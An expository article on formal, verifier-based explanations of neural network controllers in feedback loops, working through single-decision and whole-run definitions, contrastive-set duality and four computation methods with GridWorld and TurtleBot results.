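# Formal explanations of action sequences from neural network controllers in feedback loops

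## Neural controllers in feedback loops and the explanation of a single decision

A neural network controller is a neural network that chooses the actions of a robot, vehicle or program from measurements of its current situation. Engineers often produce one by deep reinforcement learning, in which the network acts many times in a simulator and training adjusts its weights to favor the choices that earned a reward. The finished controller is a large table of numbers, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the robot turned left at a given moment.

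A formal explanation of a controller's action is a small set of input values that provably forces that action, whatever the other input values are. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input value mattered, but they don't prove that any set of values forces the action.

### The feedback loop

In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, for example, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) trained controllers to steer a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot common in research, toward a target. At each step the network receives nine numbers: seven distance readings from a lidar (a laser range finder) in directions 30 degrees apart, the angle to the target, and the distance to the target. It outputs forward, left or right. The robot moves and the network runs again on new readings, so each action affects the network's next input.

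The nine numbers are the features of this controller, and one full set of values for them is a state. The controller N outputs the action N(s) in state s. The transition relation T contains the triple (s, a, s′) when state s′ can follow action a in state s. A controller together with such an environment is a reactive system. A run of length k consists of k states and k actions. The first state is a permitted starting state, each action is the controller's output in its state, and every step from one state to the next is in T.

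T is a relation, even though the controller is a function, because the state leaves out most of the world. The same researchers also trained controllers for GridWorld, in which an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid. The state there has eight features: the agent's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates, and four obstacle sensors. A sensor reads 1 if the next cell in its direction holds an obstacle, ½ if the nearest obstacle is two cells away, and 0 if it is farther off. If the right-hand sensor reads 0 and the agent moves right, its horizontal coordinate goes up by one, while its vertical coordinate and the target's coordinates stay the same. T allows the new right-hand reading to be either 0 or ½, because it depends on a cell that was out of range before the move.

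When a TurtleBot turns on the spot, the old state and the action determine eight of the nine features in the new state. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to it changes by exactly 30 degrees. Six of the seven lidar readings shift by one place, so the fourth reading before a right turn becomes the third reading after it. Only the remaining lidar reading is new information.

Separate explanations of two successive turns may both include the distance to the target. The second inclusion is redundant, because fixing the distance at step 1 already fixes it at step 2. This redundancy is harder to spot with lidar readings, where the same measurement appears under two different indices. An explanation of the second turn alone must also hold for every possible input, including inputs that could never follow the first turn, so it may keep some features fixed only to rule those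 inputs out. Explanations of a whole run avoid this by including T in their definition, but they still build on the definition for a single decision.

### What counts as an explanation of one decision

Take a controller N with feature set F, an observed input v, and the action c = N(v). A set E of features is an explanation of this decision if:

*for every input x: if x agrees with v on every feature in E, then N(x) = c.*

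If the features in E keep their observed values, the action is still c for every combination of values the other features can take in their domains. The full set F always meets this condition but is uninformative, so small sets are more useful. An explanation is minimal if removing any single feature means it is no longer an explanation, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. Every minimum explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation can have more features than a minimum one.

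A very small controller illustrates this. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1. It outputs c1 when x1 + x2 + 2·x3 is at least 2, and c2 otherwise.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 + x2 + 2·x3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | c2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | c2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | c1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | c1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | c1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | c1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | c1 |

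Let the observed input be (1,1,1), with action c1. The set {x3} is an explanation because all four rows with x3 = 1 give c1. So is {x1,x2}, because both rows with x1 = x2 = 1 give c1. But {x1} fails on (1,0,0), {x2} fails on (0,1,0), and the empty set fails on (0,0,0). The remaining sets all contain x3 and at least one unnecessary variable. The minimal explanations are therefore {x1,x2} and {x3}, and {x3} is the minimum. Bassan and colleagues use a toy network with a hidden layer that has the same two minimal explanations for the same input; the plain sum here makes the arithmetic easier.

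*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) introduced minimal explanations of this kind for probabilistic classifiers and called them prime-implicant explanations, after a notion in Boolean logic. One of the paper's classifiers predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, the decision had 30 minimal explanations, so any single one is correct but doesn't show the other 29. Even the two shortest contained nine votes each.

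Their method first compiles the entire classifier into a decision diagram, which can grow exponentially large. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided that step by encoding a neural network as constraints and using a general-purpose solver to test candidate sets one at a time. They called the result an abductive explanation, a term that much of the later literature uses.

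The strength of the guarantee depends on the range that "any values" covers. If x1 can go down to −1 in the example, {x3} is no longer an explanation, because (−1,0,1) gives a total of only 1. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, restricts every feature to a finite range, on the grounds that a network behaves unpredictably far outside its training data. It also covers a variant in which the action only has to stay the same within a set distance of the observed input. Narrowing the range can make an explanation smaller, but the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

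### Contrastive sets and the duality

One can also ask which features could have changed the outcome. A set C of features is contrastive if some input x agrees with v on every feature outside C and N(x) is not c. Not every change to the features in C has to alter the action.

At (1,1,1), no single feature is contrastive, because setting x1 or x2 alone to 0 leaves a total of 3 and setting x3 alone to 0 leaves 2. Setting both x1 and x2 to 0 also leaves 2, which still gives c1. Setting x3 and either x1 or x2 to 0 leaves 1, so the minimal contrastive sets are {x1,x3} and {x2,x3}.

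These sets and the explanations determine each other, because a set of features is an explanation exactly when it is a hitting set of the contrastive sets, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them. Suppose an explanation E and a contrastive set C had no feature in common. Then some change to the features in C would produce a different action while every feature in E kept its value, which contradicts the definition of an explanation. Conversely, if E is not an explanation, then some change to the features outside E alters the action, so those features form a contrastive set that has no feature in common with E.

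The minimal explanations are therefore exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets. Swapping the roles in the same argument shows that the minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal explanations. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality for machine-learning models by reducing it to Reiter's 1980s results on diagnosing faulty systems.

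The example is small enough to check in both directions. A set that hits both {x1,x3} and {x2,x3} must contain either x3 or both x1 and x2, so the minimal hitting sets are {x3} and {x1,x2}, which are the two minimal explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both {x3} and {x1,x2} must contain x3 and at least one of x1 and x2, so the minimal hitting sets are {x1,x3} and {x2,x3}.

Because of this duality, a feature that is contrastive on its own belongs to every explanation, so a search can fix it without testing it again. A feature that appears in no minimal contrastive set also appears in no minimal explanation. To see why, suppose feature f belongs to a minimal explanation E. Freeing f allows the action to change, by changing f and perhaps features outside E. The changed features contain a minimal contrastive set, which must share a feature with E, and f is the only feature of E that changed.

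### Testing a candidate with a verifier

A person can check eight rows by hand, but a controller with nine continuous sensor readings has infinitely many inputs, so checking a candidate explanation requires a verifier. A verifier is a program that receives a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. It either finds an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second (SAT), or proves that no such input exists (UNSAT). *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early verifier and evaluated it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

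The verifier tests a candidate E with a query whose input condition fixes the features in E at their observed values and whose output condition requires an action other than c. If the result is UNSAT, E is an explanation; if it is SAT, the verifier returns a counterexample. In the example, the result is UNSAT for {x3} and SAT for {x1}, with (1,0,0) as the counterexample. The same kind of query can test whether a set C is contrastive, which it is if the result is SAT when the features outside C are fixed.

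Even a single query can be hard to answer. Many networks consist of ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Once each node is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can answer the query quickly. But the TurtleBot controllers have two layers of 32 neurons each, and 64 ReLU nodes allow 2^64 on/off patterns, about 18 billion billion. Verifiers rule out most of these patterns in bulk, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

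*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proved that the verifier's problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, repairing flaws in the proof that came with *Reluplex*. The earlier argument for membership in NP guessed a satisfying input and checked it, but gave no bound on how many digits the input's real numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per node, and then solve the linear program. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output. Later research, such as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), works on reducing the computation the queries need.

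### Finding a minimal explanation

Greedy deletion is the standard way to compute a minimal explanation with a verifier. It starts with every feature fixed and tries freeing them one at a time. A feature stays free if the verifier returns UNSAT and is fixed again permanently if it returns SAT.

On the three-feature controller, the process tries to free the features in the order x1, x2, x3. Freeing x1 while {x2,x3} stay fixed gives UNSAT, so x1 stays free. Freeing x2 as well, with only {x3} fixed, also gives UNSAT, so x2 stays free. Freeing x3 leaves nothing fixed and gives SAT, since (0,0,0) produces c2. So x3 goes back to being fixed, and the result is {x3}.

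The procedure never has to recheck a feature that it put back. If freeing that feature allowed a different action earlier, it would still do so later, when fewer of the other features are fixed. One query per feature is therefore enough, which means three queries here, eight for a GridWorld decision and nine for a TurtleBot decision.

The result depends on the order in which features are freed, though. If the procedure starts with x3, the first query fixes {x1,x2} and is UNSAT, so x3 stays free. Freeing x1 then leaves only x2 fixed, and (0,1,0) gives c2, so x1 is fixed again. Freeing x2 leaves only x1 fixed, and (1,0,0) gives c2, so x2 is fixed again too. The procedure stops at {x1,x2}, which is minimal but twice as large as the minimum. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with x3 produce {x1,x2} and the other four find {x3}. On a real network, nobody knows the good orders in advance.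 Kolárik and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to rank the features with a heuristic importance score and try to free the least important ones first. They also describe a binary search that frees features in chunks. If the largest minimal explanation has k features out of m, the search needs on the order of k·log m queries, which saves queries when explanations are small compared with the input.

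### Finding a minimum explanation

The solver-based method of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva uses hitting sets to guarantee the smallest explanation. It keeps a list of sets that any explanation must hit. In each round it computes a smallest hitting set of the list and passes it to the verifier. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the hitting set is a minimum explanation. Otherwise the verifier returns a counterexample, and the features in which it differs from the observed input form a new set for the list.

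For the three-feature controller, the list begins empty, so the first candidate is the empty set. The verifier might return (0,0,0), which adds {x1,x2,x3} to the list. Any single feature is now a smallest hitting set, so the next candidate might be {x1}. The counterexample (1,0,0) then adds {x2,x3}. The next candidate might be {x2}, and the counterexample (0,1,0) adds {x1,x3}. Only {x3} hits all three sets with one feature, and the verifier confirms it on the fourth query. {x3} is a minimum explanation because every explanation must hit every set on the list, and no smaller set does. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

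That growth probably comes more from the problem than from the method. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an explanation with at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Under standard conjectures, the problem would therefore stay hard even for an algorithm that got the answer to every verifier query instantly. Part of the difficulty comes from letting the freed features take any value. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is only NP-complete if the freed features all take preset baseline values instead.

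The three-feature controller avoids these difficulties because it has no hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues showed that for such a network, a perceptron, finding even a minimum explanation takes only polynomial time. In the example, the total at (1,1,1) is 4 and the threshold is 2, so the total can fall by 2 without changing the decision. Freeing x1 or x2 can lower the total by 1 each, and freeing x3 can lower it by 2. Freeing the features with the smallest effect first therefore frees x1 and x2 and leaves {x3} as the minimum explanation. In a network with hidden layers, a feature no longer has a fixed effect on the output, because its effect depends on which ReLU nodes are on, which in turn depends on the other features.

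## First view: an explanation may fix features at any step

A run of k steps contains k decisions, and an explanation of why a robot took a certain path must cover all of them. Bassan and colleagues proposed what they believe is the first formal definition of such an explanation. Under their definition, the explanation can use features from every state in the run.

### The definition

An observed run has states s₁, …, sₖ and actions a₁, …, aₖ. A candidate explanation is a tuple (E₁, …, Eₖ), where Eᵢ is the set of features that keep their observed values in state sᵢ. Any of these sets can be empty. The same sensor at two steps counts as two features, so an eight-step GridWorld run has 64 features.

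The tuple is an explanation of the run if:

*for all states z₁, …, zₖ: if T(zᵢ, N(zᵢ), zᵢ₊₁) holds for every i from 1 to k−1, and zᵢ agrees with sᵢ on every feature in Eᵢ for every i from 1 to k, then N(zᵢ) = aᵢ for every i from 1 to k.*

The states z₁, …, zₖ are an alternative history, a sequence of states that might have occurred instead of the observed one. The first condition allows only histories that the transition relation permits. It uses N(zᵢ), the action the controller would choose in the alternative state, so a different action at step 1 can lead to a different second state. The second condition keeps only the histories that match the observed run on the fixed features. In every history that meets both conditions, the controller must choose the observed action at every step. When k is 1, the first condition disappears, leaving the definition for a single decision.

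The size of an explanation is the total number of features in E₁, …, Eₖ. "Minimal" and "minimum" mean the same as for a single decision, with the features of all steps counted together.

The formula doesn't require z₁ to be a permitted starting state, although the definition of a run requires this of s₁. An explanation must therefore also hold for histories that begin where no real run could. Adding the condition could make some explanations smaller and could never increase the minimum size.

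### The three-feature controller over two steps

The three-feature controller outputs c1 when x1 + x2 + 2·x3 is at least 2. Suppose it runs for two steps, first in state (1,1,1) and then in state (1,0,1), and outputs c1 both times. The environment's only rule is that x3 never changes. The other two features can change in any way, whatever the action.

The minimum explanation for the first decision alone is {x3}. The minimum explanation for the second alone is also {x3}, because x1 and x2 add up to only 1 in that state and can't reach the threshold without x3. Joining the two gives ({x3}, {x3}), which is a correct explanation of the run but not a minimal one.

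Fixing x3 in only the first state is enough. It leaves 16 permitted histories, since x1 and x2 can take four combinations at each step. In all 16, x3 is 1 at both steps, so the total is at least 2 and the controller outputs c1 twice. The explanation is ({x3}, ∅), where ∅ is the empty set. Bassan and colleagues get the same result for their own toy network, using the same two states and rule.

| Fixed at step 1 | Fixed at step 2 | Result |
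|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | fails on (0,0,0), (0,0,0) |
| x1, x2 | x1, x2 | fails on (1,1,0), (1,0,0) |
| x3 | nothing | minimum explanation |
| x3 | x3 | explanation, but not minimal |

The second row shows that an explanation that works for a shorter run can fail for a longer one. The set {x1,x2} was a minimal explanation of the first decision, but fixing x1 and x2, even at every step, does not guarantee the second. The rule about x3 also applies backwards in time, so (∅, {x3}) meets the definition too, even though it "explains" the action at step 1 by a value observed at step 2.

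Without the rule, x3 can change between steps. Then the explanation ({x3}, ∅) fails, because (0,0,0) can follow (1,1,1). Fixing the whole first state fails for the same reason. The second action now depends on information that arrives after the first state, so an explanation must include a feature from step 2.

The main reason for allowing features from any step is that the first state alone may not determine later sensor readings. In GridWorld, for example, an obstacle can come into sensor range halfway through a run, and the first state doesn't determine whether one will. Bassan and colleagues show an eight-step run whose minimum explanation has five of the 64 features: four from the first step and a sensor reading from the sixth.

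### Contrastive sets for a run

The matching definition of a contrastive set also uses a tuple, (C₁, …, Cₖ). The tuple is contrastive if T permits a history that agrees with the observed run on every feature outside these sets but differs from it in at least one action, at any step.

In the two-step example, when the rule applies, the only minimal contrastive set is ({x3}, {x3}). Changing x3 to 0 at both steps gives the history (1,1,0), (1,0,0). The first total is 2, so the first action is still c1, but the second total is 1, so the second action becomes c2. Although {x3} is contrastive for the second decision in isolation, freeing x3 only at step 2 of the sequence changes nothing, because x3 is still 1 at step 1 and the rule carries that value forward.

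The duality from the single-step case still holds. A set that hits ({x3}, {x3}) must contain x3 at step 1 or step 2. The minimal such sets are ({x3}, ∅) and (∅, {x3}), which are the two minimal explanations of the run.

### Why a run can need less than the sum of its steps

The example generalizes, and the proof comes from earlier research on ordinary classifiers. We can treat the whole run as one large input, the whole action sequence as one class, and the transition relation as background knowledge about which inputs can occur. The k-step definition then has the same form as the one Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) used in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* for classifiers whose features depend on one another.

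Yu and colleagues proved that every minimal explanation found without background knowledge contains a minimal explanation that takes the knowledge into account. A set of features that forces the class on all inputs also forces it on the possible inputs, which are a subset, and greedy deletion can then remove any features that are no longer needed. So joining the explanations of a run's single steps always gives a correct explanation of the run, though it may include unnecessary features. The smallest explanation of the run therefore never has more features than the smallest single-step explanations combined. In the two-step example, it has 1 feature, while the single-step explanations have 2 in total.

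Background knowledge has the opposite effect on contrastive sets. It can make minimal ones larger, as happened to {x3} at step 2, because every contrastive set computed with the knowledge contains one computed without it. Yu and colleagues also proved that the duality still holds when background knowledge is used.

Explanations shrink more when the rules tie the features together more tightly. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give an extreme case: if X1 being true implies that X2 to Xₙ are true as well, then X1 alone can replace an explanation containing all n features. A TurtleBot turning on the spot comes fairly close to this. An eight-step run in which the robot keeps turning right has 72 features. The nine in the first state and the one new lidar reading in each of the seven later states determine all the others,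 so 16 features are always enough, and a minimum explanation may need far fewer.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect on classifiers, using rules that a program had extracted from the training data. For a neural network with binary weights that predicts income from census records, the smallest explanations shrank from an average of 7.51 features to 3.00, and the smallest contrastive sets grew from 1.40 to 2.15. These figures don't carry over directly to controllers. The extracted rules held for about 99% of new records, so the shorter explanations are only as reliable as the rules.

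The formula treats T as a condition, not as part of what the fixed features must guarantee, and this choice affects the length of explanations. Gorji and Rubin compared the two options for classifiers and found that the first gives the shortest explanations and the second the longest. In the two-step example, the second option would count every history that breaks the rule as a failure, so ({x3}, ∅) would fail on (1,1,1), (1,0,0), which the rule forbids. Only ({x3}, {x3}) would then be minimal.

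A shorter explanation is not always better, however. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that a rule connecting two features can make one of them an explanation of the classifier's decision, even if the classifier ignores that feature.

### What the definition takes for granted

Someone has to know the transition relation and write it down. Bassan and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. For TurtleBot, they covered only runs in which every action, except perhaps the last, is a turn. Driving forward is harder to describe because its effect on the lidar readings depends on the shape of the room.

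The effect of an error in T depends on whether T permits too much or too little. If it permits too much, explanations stay correct but may be longer than necessary. The TurtleBot rules permit too much when the robot turns right and then left. The robot faces its original direction again, so in a room where nothing moves, the first lidar reading should return to its old value. The rules leave that reading unconstrained because they relate only neighboring states.

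If T permits too little, the guarantee may fail, because the test leaves out histories that could happen. The GridWorld rules printed in the paper's appendix seem to have this problem. When an agent moves toward an obstacle two cells away, its sensor reading should go from ½ to 1. But the rules exclude that move, because they require the readings before and after it to add up to no more than 1. This may be a misprint that isn't in the researchers' code. Either way, an explanation of a run is a proof about T, and it applies to the robot only as far as T describes the robot's surroundings correctly.

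The controller must also be deterministic. Reinforcement learning can produce controllers that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Even fixing every feature at every step might not force such a controller to repeat the observed actions, so a run could have no explanation.

The definition covers a finite run, and its guarantee ends with the last observed action. An explanation of eight steps does not guarantee the ninth action, and extending it to the ninth may require fixing features from any of the nine states.

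Finally, every action has to match exactly. Suppose a GridWorld agent moved up and then right. Moving right and then up can lead to the same cell, but it still counts as a failure, so the explanation has to include enough features to rule it out. This is appropriate for explaining why the agent took this exact path, but for someone who only wants to know why it reached the target, the explanation may contain features that don't matter. Exact matching would be even stricter for a controller that outputs a steering angle, because a change of a thousandth of a degree would count as a different action.

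### Controllers with memory

Bassan and colleagues write that their approach extends to any k-step system with a neural network, including recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. They tested it only on controllers that choose an action from the current state alone, and the GridWorld controllers have just two layers of eight neurons each.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) gives a formal model that shows what the extension would involve. At each step, a recurrent controller receives an observation and its hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, and returns an action and a new hidden state. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions at different times.

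One way to fit this into the k-step definition is to treat the hidden state as part of the state and add its update rule to T. The formula then applies unchanged. But an explanation could consist largely of hidden values, and an engineer would learn very little from knowing that the 14th memory cell held 0.3 at step 2.

The alternative is to let explanations fix only observations. The formula still makes sense for a whole run, given a specified set of hidden states the controller can start with. But if the current observation doesn't determine the action without the memory, a single decision may have no explanation, which would leave no single-step explanations to combine.

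The computation would probably be harder as well. A verifier can test a candidate explanation of a run by unrolling, which encodes k successive calls of the controller as one network about k times as large. Hosseini and colleagues report that unrolling recurrent networks makes them grow quickly with the number of steps, and that an earlier, more direct encoding still often produced queries that were infeasible to solve. Their method is up to ten times faster than previous ones, but it checks whether an agent meets a requirement, such as staying in a safe region, and doesn't search for explanations.

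*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test. Kar and colleagues computed explanations for spiking networks, whose neurons add up incoming signals over several time steps and reset to zero after firing. The networks classified images of handwritten digits, and some received each image over up to 16 time steps. Kar and colleagues avoided one way of encoding the images because it needed more time steps, which would have made explanations much harder to find. These networks have memory, but they aren't controllers, because each makes a single classification and its output doesn't affect what it receives next.

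## Computing explanations that span a run: four methods and their results

An eight-step TurtleBot run has 72 features and therefore 2^72 candidate sets, too many to test one by one. Bassan and colleagues propose four methods that find an explanation of a run by sending only some of its candidate sets to a verifier. The methods differ mainly in how many copies of the controller each query contains and how many queries the search needs.

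The three-feature controller again illustrates the steps, with the same two-step run through (1,1,1) and (1,0,1) and the same rule that x3 never changes.

### Method 1: unroll the whole run

The most direct method treats the run as one large decision. It unrolls the controller into k copies and adds the transition relation T as constraints between their inputs. Any algorithm for explaining a single decision then works on the unrolled network. Greedy deletion finds a minimal explanation, and the hitting-set algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues finds a minimum one.

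In the example, greedy deletion starts with six fixed features. If it works through step 1 first, it frees x1, x2 and x3 there. It can free x3 because x3 is still fixed at step 2, and the rule implies the same value at step 1. At step 2 it frees x1 and x2 but has to keep x3. The result is (∅, {x3}), one of the two minimum explanations of this run.

The difficulty is that each query is large. A TurtleBot controller has 64 ReLU nodes, so eight copies have 512, and the worst-case time for a query grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The output condition also grows, because the verifier must consider a change in any of the eight actions. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) gives the same reason for why controllers trained by reinforcement learning are harder to verify than networks that run only once.

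### Method 2: explain each step separately

This method computes an explanation for each of the k decisions and joins the results, leaving T out of the search. Each query contains one state and one copy of the network, and the k searches can run in parallel.

The joined set is always correct, but it can be redundant. In the example, the method returns ({x3}, {x3}) even when it uses the smallest explanation of each step.

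### Method 3: work forward and delete features

Forward deletion takes T into account but still needs only one copy of the network per query. It works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at every step to its observed value.
2. Apply greedy deletion to the features of step 1, as if a₁ were a single decision.
3. Keep the result for step 1 and treat the features of step 2 in the same way. The query now contains the first two states and the rules that connect them, but it asks only whether the second action can differ from a₂.
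4. Continue to step k. At step i, the query contains the first i states and asks only about aᵢ.

Asking about a single action is enough because of a lemma by Bassan and colleagues, which shows that if freeing a feature at step i changes any action, it changes aᵢ. When the search reaches step i, the features it kept at earlier steps already force the first i−1 actions, so freeing a feature at step i can't change those. Everything after step i is still fixed at its observed value, so if aᵢ stays the same, the controller goes on to receive the observed states and choose the observed actions.

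The lemma also removes the other copies of the network. The definition of an explanation contains the condition T(z₁, N(z₁), z₂). During forward deletion the first action can only be a₁, so the query can use that constant instead. At step 2, a candidate passes the test if:

*for all states z₁ and z₂: if T(z₁, a₁, z₂) holds, z₁ agrees with s₁ on E₁, and z₂ agrees with s₂ on E₂, then N(z₂) = a₂.*

Here N is applied only once, to the second state. The query for the last step of an eight-step TurtleBot run has 72 input variables but still only 64 ReLU nodes. The variables from earlier steps occur only in the transition rules, which are simple equations.

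On the two-step example, the search first frees x1 and x2 at step 1 and keeps x3, as it would for a single decision. At step 2 it frees x1 and x2, because x3 is still 1, and then x3, because the rule copies its fixed value from step 1. After six queries it returns ({x3}, ∅).

The result still depends on the order in which the search tries the features. If it starts with x3 at step 1, it keeps x1 and x2 there and then has to keep x3 at step 2, for a total of three features. Bassan and colleagues state that forward deletion always returns a minimal explanation, but whether ({x1,x2}, {x3}) counts as minimal depends on whether a later observation may explain an earlier action.

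A recursive version of the forward search looks for a minimum explanation by trying every subset of the features at step 1. For each subset that forces a₁, it tries every subset at step 2, and so on to the end of the run, and then returns the smallest complete explanation. It has to try non-minimal sets at each step too, because a feature that isn't needed to force a₁ may determine several features later on.

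Even in the example, this search takes 48 queries, while deletion needed six. It tests eight subsets at step 1. Five of them force c1, and each of these leads to eight more tests at step 2. The paper's pseudo-code returns its result before it has dealt with the last step, which is probably a mistake.

### Method 4: trace contrastive sets backward

The fourth method collects contrastive sets and then computes a smallest hitting set of them, which by the duality is a minimum explanation.

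Small contrastive sets are often easy to find, which reduces the work of collecting them all. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives two reasons, both for explanations of single decisions. First, neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes in their input, so altering one or two features is often enough to change the output. Second, a query that tests such a small set fixes all the other features, which leaves the verifier little to search. In greedy deletion, by contrast, the verifier has to search a larger space as more features are freed.

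The backward search applies this idea to a run:

1. Take a step i and ignore the others. Test each single feature to see whether changing it can alter aᵢ. Then test the pairs that don't contain a contrastive single feature, then larger sets in the same way. This gives all the minimal contrastive sets for that decision.
2. For each such set C, fix all of step i−1 and add T. Ask whether changing C can still alter aᵢ. If the result is SAT, C is *independent*, and the search adds it to the collection as it is.
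3. If the result is UNSAT, try freeing features at step i−1 as well, one query for each nonempty set of them. If one of these sets makes the change possible, C is *dependent*. Join the two sets and trace the result back to step i−2 in the same way.
4. If no set at step i−1 makes the change possible, C is *spurious*, and the search discards it.
5. After going through all the steps, compute a minimum hitting set of the collection.

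The search can go back one step at a time because T relates only neighboring states. If one state is completely fixed, nothing that changes before it can affect anything after it. A second lemma in the paper shows that the features in a minimal contrastive set therefore come from consecutive steps, the last of which is the step whose action changes.

A TurtleBot that turns right twice illustrates the difference between independent and dependent sets. Suppose that changing one lidar reading could alter its third action. If it is the seventh reading, which only came into view with the second turn, the set is independent. If it is the third reading, the set is dependent, because the same measurement was the fourth reading at step 2 and the fifth at step 1. It can't change unless those two also change, so the contrastive set for the run contains three features, and an explanation has to include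 only one of them.

A spurious set would arise if the three-feature controller's environment always set x3 to 1 after the first step. Changing x3 would still alter the second decision considered on its own. But no change to the first state could produce a second state with x3 = 0, so the search would discard the set.

In the two-step example with the actual rule, the search first finds the two minimal contrastive sets of the step 1 decision, {x1,x3} and {x2,x3}. It adds both to the collection because there is no earlier step to check. At step 2 it finds {x3}. This set isn't independent, because the rule doesn't allow x3 to change when step 1 is fixed. Freeing x3 at step 1 as well makes the change possible, so the set is dependent, and the search adds ({x3}, {x3}).

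| Found at | Contrastive set for that decision | Type | Added to the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | {x1,x3} | no earlier step | ({x1,x3}, ∅) |
| Step 1 | {x2,x3} | no earlier step | ({x2,x3}, ∅) |
| Step 2 | {x3} | dependent | ({x3}, {x3}) |

Only feature x3 at step 1 belongs to all three sets, so the minimum hitting set is ({x3}, ∅), the same explanation that forward deletion found.

Under the definition for a whole run, this example has only one minimal contrastive set, ({x3}, {x3}). The two sets from step 1 don't meet that definition, because fixing the second state also fixes x3 at step 1. The backward search still adds them because it examines step 1 without the later steps. Extra sets can't make the final explanation incorrect, but they can make it larger than necessary.

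When the search traces a set backward, it can skip any combination that contains a contrastive set it has already found, because the result wouldn't be minimal. The collection of contrastive sets also makes it quick to check explanations from other sources, such as LIME or SHAP, since a proposed explanation is correct if it contains at least one element of every set.

An incomplete collection of contrastive sets still gives a lower limit on the size of the minimum explanation, because every explanation must contain at least one feature from each set. For single decisions, Bassan and Katz search only for contrastive sets with one or two features. If the resulting limit is five and greedy deletion has found an explanation with seven features, that explanation is at most 1.4 times as large as the minimum.

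### The experiments

Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on GridWorld and TurtleBot controllers, which they trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| | GridWorld | TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|
| Features per state | 8 | 9 |
| Actions | up, down, left, right | forward, left, right |
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 8 neurons | 2 layers of 32 neurons |
| Controllers | 10 | 100 |
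| Original runs | 100, with 6 to 14 steps | 100, with 6 to 8 steps |
| Runs tested | 931 | 647 |

The GridWorld controllers earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise. The TurtleBot task comes from Amir and colleagues. Their robot's lidar sensors have a range of one meter and cover the 180 degrees in front of it. At each step, the controller earns a reward proportional to how much closer the robot came to the target, minus a small time penalty. It also gains 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for a collision. Amir and colleagues used hidden layers of 16 neurons, half as many as in the explanation experiments.

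The runs within each set, 931 for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot, overlap heavily because Bassan and colleagues tested each original run's first step, its first two steps, and so on up to the full length. Since every original run has at least six steps, 600 of the 647 TurtleBot runs have six steps or fewer. The average TurtleBot run has just under four steps and about 34 features. The average GridWorld run has between five and six steps and between 40 and 50 features.

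The verifier was Marabou, a tool for checking properties of neural networks, and the RC2 solver computed the hitting sets for the backward search. The time limit for searching a run of i steps was 3·i hours, which is 24 hours for eight steps and 42 hours for 14.

The table shows the average time and explanation size, along with the share of runs that each method solved within the limit.

| Goal | Method | GridWorld time (s) | GridWorld size | GridWorld solved | TurtleBot time (s) | TurtleBot size | TurtleBot solved |
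|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1, unrolled | 304 | 33 | 98% | 1,084 | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal | 2, separate steps | 1 | 34 | 99.9% | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal | 3, forward | 1 | 18 | 99.7% | 764 | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum | 1, unrolled | 405 | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 | 27.1% |
| Minimum | 2, separate steps | 4 | 35 | 98.3% | 77 | 17 | 100% |
| Minimum | 3, forward | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% | 637 | 6 | 28.8% |
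| Minimum | 4, backward | 39 | 7 | 99.7% | 267 | 5 | 96.8% |

Unlike in the other rows, the first-column labels "minimal" and "minimum" in the rows for separate steps describe the explanation of each step, and the joined set is usually neither.

Explaining the steps separately is fast, but it produces large explanations. In the search for minimum explanations on GridWorld, the joined sets had 35 features on average, five times as many as those from the backward search. On TurtleBot, they had 17, compared with 5 from the backward search. Most of the features are there only because the search didn't use T.

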